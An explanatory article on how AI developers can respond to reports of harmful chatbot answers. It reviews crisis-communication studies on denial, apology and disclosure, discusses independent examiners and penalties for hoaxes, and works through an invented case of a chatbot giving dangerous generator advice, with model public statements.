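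| What the developer did | Chance that the report is true |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| Searched logs that would miss half of real answers | About 5% |
| Searched logs that would miss one real answer in 50 | About 0.2% |

The developer should say which records it searched and whether they were complete. "We searched the logs for this account, but those from before May 1 have expired" lets readers judge how thorough the search was. Most people hear "We have no evidence of this" as a denial, even when the speaker means only that the search has just begun.

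Too much hedging can also do harm. If the developer's complete log of the conversation shows a different answer, the developer should say plainly that the screenshot is false. Otherwise dangerous advice will keep circulating with the company's name on it.

Admitting that it doesn't yet know what happened may bring a company a day of bad headlines. If it denies a true report, users may keep following the bad advice, and others who got the same answer may decide that they misremembered it. The company's engineers may also stop investigating. When somebody finds the log that confirms the report, the company will have to explain why it was so sure as well as what went wrong.

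### What experiments have found

Researchers have tested apologies, denials and silence, mostly by asking people to react to invented scandals. These studies measure what people think of the accused rather than whether a statement kept anyone safe.

Situational crisis communication theory, a leading approach, advises organizations to match their response to how much responsibility people assign them. A company facing a false rumor can deny it, while one that caused an accident through negligence should apologize and make amends. *Effects of attributed responsibility and response strategies on organizational reputation* (Ma and Zhan, 2016) combined 35 investigations from 24 studies. The more responsible people held an organization, the worse they thought of it, with a correlation of −0.54. Matching the response to the responsibility correlated with reputation at only 0.23. Squaring these correlations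 shows that attributed responsibility accounts for about 29% of the variation in reputation, and matching the response for about 5%. The wording of a statement apparently matters much less than whether people think the company was to blame.

#### Denials that later prove false

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, showed students a filmed interview with an accountant applying for a job. The interviewer mentioned an allegation that she had filed a false tax return for a client. Some students heard that she hadn't known the tax rules, and others that she had done it deliberately. The applicant either apologized and promised it wouldn't happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics. In the second of two experiments, 444 students then read an official ruling that she was guilty or innocent, and rated her integrity from 1 to 7:

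| Allegation and ruling | After an apology | After a denial |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't know the rules, guilty | 4.60 | 2.62 |
| Didn't know the rules, innocent | 5.34 | 5.07 |
| Did it deliberately, guilty | 2.63 | 2.72 |
| Did it deliberately, innocent | 3.39 | 5.30 |

When the applicant had merely been ignorant, a false denial lowered her rating by about two points, or one and a half standard deviations, a very large effect. The students thought her about as dishonest as an accountant who had broken the rules on purpose. A developer that denies an ordinary software fault could likewise lead people who doubted its skill to doubt its honesty too.

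The students also rated how likely they were to hire her. If the allegation was ignorance, denying it rather than apologizing raised her rating by 0.11 points when she was innocent and lowered it by 1.36 when she was guilty. On those figures, denial gives a higher expected rating only if the chance of innocence is above 1.36 / (1.36 + 0.11), or about 93%. If the allegation was deliberate wrongdoing, the threshold falls to about 49%, because apologizing for something so serious when innocent also does a lot of damage.

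These thresholds are only illustrative. They compare denial with full confession, and an innocent company shouldn't confess either. Kim and colleagues did not test an answer such as "We don't know yet, and we will tell you at five o'clock."

In *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) tested a refusal to confirm or deny, which is closer to admitting uncertainty than an apology or a denial is. It worked poorly in two laboratory studies with participants from two countries. Like an apology, it did nothing to dispel suspicion of guilt, and like a denial, it offered no promise to do better. A developer that admits it doesn't know something should therefore also say what it is doing to find out.

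#### A result that favors denial

*Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt* (Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis, 2017) describes an experiment in which 282 students in Sweden read invented newspaper articles about an energy company accused of bribery. In some versions the evidence was weak, and in others a hidden camera had filmed an official taking money. The company then either confessed and apologized or denied everything.

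When the evidence was weak, students rated the company's integrity at 3.59 out of 7 after a denial and 2.44 after an apology, a gap of about 1.1 standard deviations. With the hidden-camera footage, ratings were still higher after a denial (3.16) than after an apology (2.43), but the gap was about 0.6 standard deviations.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the accountant experiment, which involved bribery, a deliberate act, and in which nobody proved the company guilty. In *Debunking the myth of denial's effectiveness in crisis communication*, Coombs, Holladay and Claeys (2016) argue that studies which leave out the later verdict make denial look better than it is. In their experiments on management misconduct, people were angrier at an organization that denied responsibility and was then found responsible. Describing positive action protected the organization's reputation better than denial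 or silence.

But Kim and colleagues' study included a verdict, and a false denial of deliberate wrongdoing still did no further damage to the accountant's integrity rating, although students thought her less competent and were much less willing to hire her. A dishonest company could take that as encouragement to lie, but Fuoli and colleagues reject that use of their own findings and write that companies should never lie to the people who depend on them. For a developer, the danger to users is reason enough not to lie, since a denial that protects the company's image can still leave people following lethal advice.

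#### Disclosing bad news first

Researchers call it "stealing thunder" when someone reveals their own wrongdoing before anybody else does. Earlier studies generally found that people judge the wrongdoer less harshly as a result. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) examines what someone can usefully add to such an admission before all the facts are known.

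In the main experiment, 201 Canadian students read about a politician whose team had accepted money from a banned donor. Either an oversight committee or the politician himself revealed the donation. In some versions he also explained why he had come forward, or how his team had found the donation. Across six experiments, both kinds of explanation made the wrongdoer seem more trustworthy and credible, but not more expert.

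A developer could use the same approach. It may not know why its model gave a bad answer, but it can explain how it discovered the problem, as Anthropic did in October 2026 when it disclosed actions that no outsider had reported. The experiments were about invented individuals, though, and a large company may get less credit. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that disclosing first helped an organization when readers weren't explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. People who already suspect a company of managing its image may see a voluntary disclosure as another attempt to do so.

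#### AI failures and other companies' reputations

Research on AI failures is newer, and there is less of it. *The Role of Ethics of Care Messaging in AI Crisis Communication* (Choi, 2024) compared denials, excuses and apologies. According to PR Daily's *The best way to respond to an AI crisis*, denial worked worst, and excuses and apologies did not differ significantly. Choi added that denial might still suit a falsely accused organization.

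In *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*, Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025) showed 586 Americans a news story about an invented airline whose chatbot had failed. The airline always blamed its customers for misusing the chatbot, but in half the versions it also expressed sympathy for them. When the story itself blamed the customers, sympathy raised the airline's reputation from 3.96 to 4.28 out of 7. When the story blamed the airline, the chatbot or its developers, sympathy raised it from 3.46 to 4.29.

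So kind wording can make blaming the user more acceptable, whether or not the user is to blame. The airline didn't accept responsibility in any version of the experiment, so the results can't show that blaming customers works better than admitting a fault.

A failure at one company can also damage others. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) concludes from two experiments that people hold one AI's immoral act against AIs in general. *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand* (De Freitas, 2025) also finds that one failure lowers trust in other AI systems, and that people blame a company more if it has exaggerated what its AI can do.

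Wang and Laufer (2025), in *Managing spillover crises in the age of generative AI*, explain this as guilt by association, which is most likely when companies seem similar and the fault seems typical of the technology. They advise the other companies to stress that the technical problem is unique to the company in trouble and to describe how their own systems differ. This advice comes from case studies and theory. It is risky for chatbots because different models often learn from similar text and share weaknesses, so a rival that denies having the problem before testing its own model could be wrong.

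All of this research leaves long-term effects uncertain. *When the Algorithm Becomes the Brand Crisis* (2026), a review, finds stronger evidence about immediate blame and trust than about lasting reputation or market performance.

### Who could speak for AI as the FDA did for Pepsi?

In 1993 Pepsi had an obvious reason to deny the syringe stories, so it helped that the FDA's commissioner could say nobody had proved any of them. Federal law authorizes the FDA to investigate tampering with the products it regulates, so its inspectors could open cans and its chemists could test them without relying on Pepsi's word.

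As of December 2026, no body seems able to do this for chatbots. The closest is probably the European Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents from the providers of the most powerful models and evaluate those models. But its job is to enforce the AI Act, and it has no routine way to look up one user's conversation and announce the result that week. California's emergency office receives reports of catastrophic incidents, and most complaints about a chatbot's advice don't qualify.

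State attorneys general can demand records, but several are suing OpenAI, so they would be speaking as its opponents. A judge can order a company to release its logs, though in the Tumbler Ridge case this took months. Private evaluators such as METR have the technical skill, but they need a developer's invitation.

An authority that could confirm or contradict a report within days would need:

- The user's permission to read the conversation, or a legal power to do so without it.
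- The full log, including the system prompt, any edited branches and the records of the filters.
- A way to search for similar answers to other users, with names removed.
- The model version that was running at the time.
- The right to publish its finding without the developer's approval, even if the finding is "we can't tell."

An examiner's right to publish its findings matters most. The FDA's statements helped Pepsi because the agency was equally free to announce that it had found a contaminated can. If developers choose which cases an examiner sees, or can block an unwelcome result, a finding in their favor will persuade few people.

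Independent authorities can make mistakes too. The FDA had to apologize to the couple who reported the first Pepsi syringe. Like the companies it checks, an AI authority would need to be careful not to claim more than it knows. Until one exists, a developer and a complainant could agree on an outside examiner and promise in advance to let the result be published.

### Should false reports be a crime?

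The Federal Anti-Tampering Act makes some false reports about products a crime. Under the U.S. Code, prosecutors have to prove each of the following:

- The speaker claimed that somebody had tainted a consumer product.
- The claim was false, and the speaker knew it.
- Other people could reasonably be expected to believe it.
- The tainting, if real, would have created a risk of death or bodily injury. Even a temporary injury counts.
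- The product or the results of the claim affected interstate or foreign commerce.

The last requirement is fairly easy to meet. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Communicating False Information About A Consumer Product* explains that the law can apply when the product no longer affects commerce but the lie causes something that does, such as a recall. A federal appeals court held in 1995 that it is enough if the product once crossed a state line.

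A forged chatbot answer would probably fall outside this law. The law covers medical devices, including some medical software, but a prosecutor would still have to persuade a court that a forged answer amounts to tainting. A company that loses money because of a forgery might be able to sue the forger under other laws.

#### The case for penalties

Hoaxes have victims besides the company. After the false claim about a finger in Wendy's chili, restaurant workers had their hours cut. The threat of prosecution may have ended some of the Pepsi tampering stories quickly. Forging a chatbot's answer takes only a few minutes, so some deterrent seems reasonable.

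#### The risk to honest people

Some people who withdraw a story under threat of prison may have been telling the truth. They may not know that the law doesn't punish honest mistakes, or may not trust investigators to believe them. The danger is greater with a chatbot because the accused company usually holds the proof. A user whose conversation has expired can't show that it existed, and if the developer searches for it and finds nothing, an honest user may look like a forger.

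Suppose a developer gets 1,000 complaints, of which 100 are true, 50 are hoaxes and the rest are honest mistakes. If a new criminal penalty stops 40 of the hoaxes but also scares off 10 people with true reports, the developer saves perhaps a few hours of log searches but loses 10 chances to find a fault that could hurt other users. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why such a penalty makes less sense for AI than for soft drinks, where each false report could occupy a laboratory for days.

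A narrow penalty for proven forgery is defensible. The prosecutor should need positive evidence, such as an edited file or a complete log showing a different answer, and a missing log should never be enough. The accused should get the same log as the developer, and an outside expert should check it. Developers should keep legal threats out of their first replies. A parent who found glass in a jar in 1986 might well have kept quiet after reading about Gerber's lawsuit against Maryland.

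### Two model statements

PRNEWS's *The New Crisis Window*, written by the head of a public relations agency, recommends that companies plan for the first two hours of an AI crisis instead of the first 48. It suggests that an opening statement explain what the company knows and is doing, and who might be affected. Two hours is a sensible target if people are in danger, but the statement should also tell users how to protect themselves and admit what the company doesn't know.

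Here is an invented example. On a Tuesday morning, a woman posts a screenshot in which a chatbot called Larkspur advises that a gasoline generator is safe in a garage if the door is open. She writes that her father followed the advice and is in the hospital with carbon monoxide poisoning. The developer could publish this within two hours:

> **Tuesday, 11 a.m.** A screenshot posted today appears to show Larkspur saying you can run a generator in a garage with the door open. This advice is wrong and could kill you. Run generators only outdoors, well away from doors and windows. If you feel dizzy or sick near one, get into fresh air and call emergency services. We don't know yet whether Larkspur wrote this. We have contacted the person who posted it. We haven't found the conversation in our logs, but we are still searching them. For now, Larkspur will add a carbon monoxide warning to every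 answer about generators. If you received similar advice, please keep the conversation and report it through the link below. We will post an update here by 5 p.m. today, even if we have nothing new.

The safety advice is correct whether or not the screenshot is genuine, so the developer would never have to take it back. By the afternoon it has found the log:

> **Tuesday, 5 p.m.** Larkspur did write the advice in the screenshot. We found the conversation in our logs this afternoon. The user had asked an ordinary safety question and had done nothing to provoke the answer. We are sorry. We have found 14 similar answers, all given since we updated Larkspur on Thursday. We are contacting those users now and have gone back to the earlier version. We don't know yet why the update caused this or whether we have found every case. We also can't say what part the answer played in the man's illness.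 Please ignore any advice from Larkspur to run a generator in a garage or anywhere else indoors. With the family's permission, we will give the log to an outside examiner. Our next update will be here by noon on Wednesday.

In the second statement, the developer confirms what its model wrote without claiming to know what caused the illness. A lawyer might object to the opening sentence, but the log would probably come out in a lawsuit anyway, and other people may be relying on the same advice now.

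If the log had instead shown Larkspur telling the woman to keep the generator outdoors, the developer could have written, "Our complete log of this conversation shows different advice from the screenshot." The developer should still have repeated the safety warning, because the people who saw the false advice would have needed it just as much.

### Correcting a mistaken statement

A developer that gets something wrong should correct it as soon as it knows, everywhere it made the original claim. It should restate the claim, say it was wrong, and explain how the mistake happened. Quietly editing the old page would leave anyone who had already read it misinformed. Johnson & Johnson told the press about the cyanide at its plant the morning after learning of it, and the embarrassment was brief.

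The correction should also tell people what to do differently. If the developer has said that a fault affected only one version of its model and then finds it in another, users of the other version need to know which answers to recheck. The developer should contact reporters who repeated the mistaken claim, and anyone whose complaint was rejected because of that claim.

Even an accurate denial can mislead people if they read too much into it. A company that exposes a forged ban notice, as Anthropic did in January 2026, could add that it sometimes bans people by mistake and explain how to appeal.

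### When the complainant was sincere but wrong

Suppose the woman's father had used another company's app with a similar name and logo. Larkspur's developer should call her before it publishes anything. It should explain what it searched, offer her a copy of any records from her account, and ask whether she has anything that points to a different explanation, since she may know something the developer has missed.

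The developer can ask her to correct her post, but it shouldn't threaten her or close her account if she refuses. It shouldn't publish her name or call her report a hoax. It could fairly say in public, "The answer came from another company's app. The person who reported it did so in good faith." If the developer can't tell whether she was sincere, it can leave out the second sentence without accusing her.

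With her permission, it should also pass the report to the company that made the other app, because that chatbot may still be telling people to run generators in their garages.
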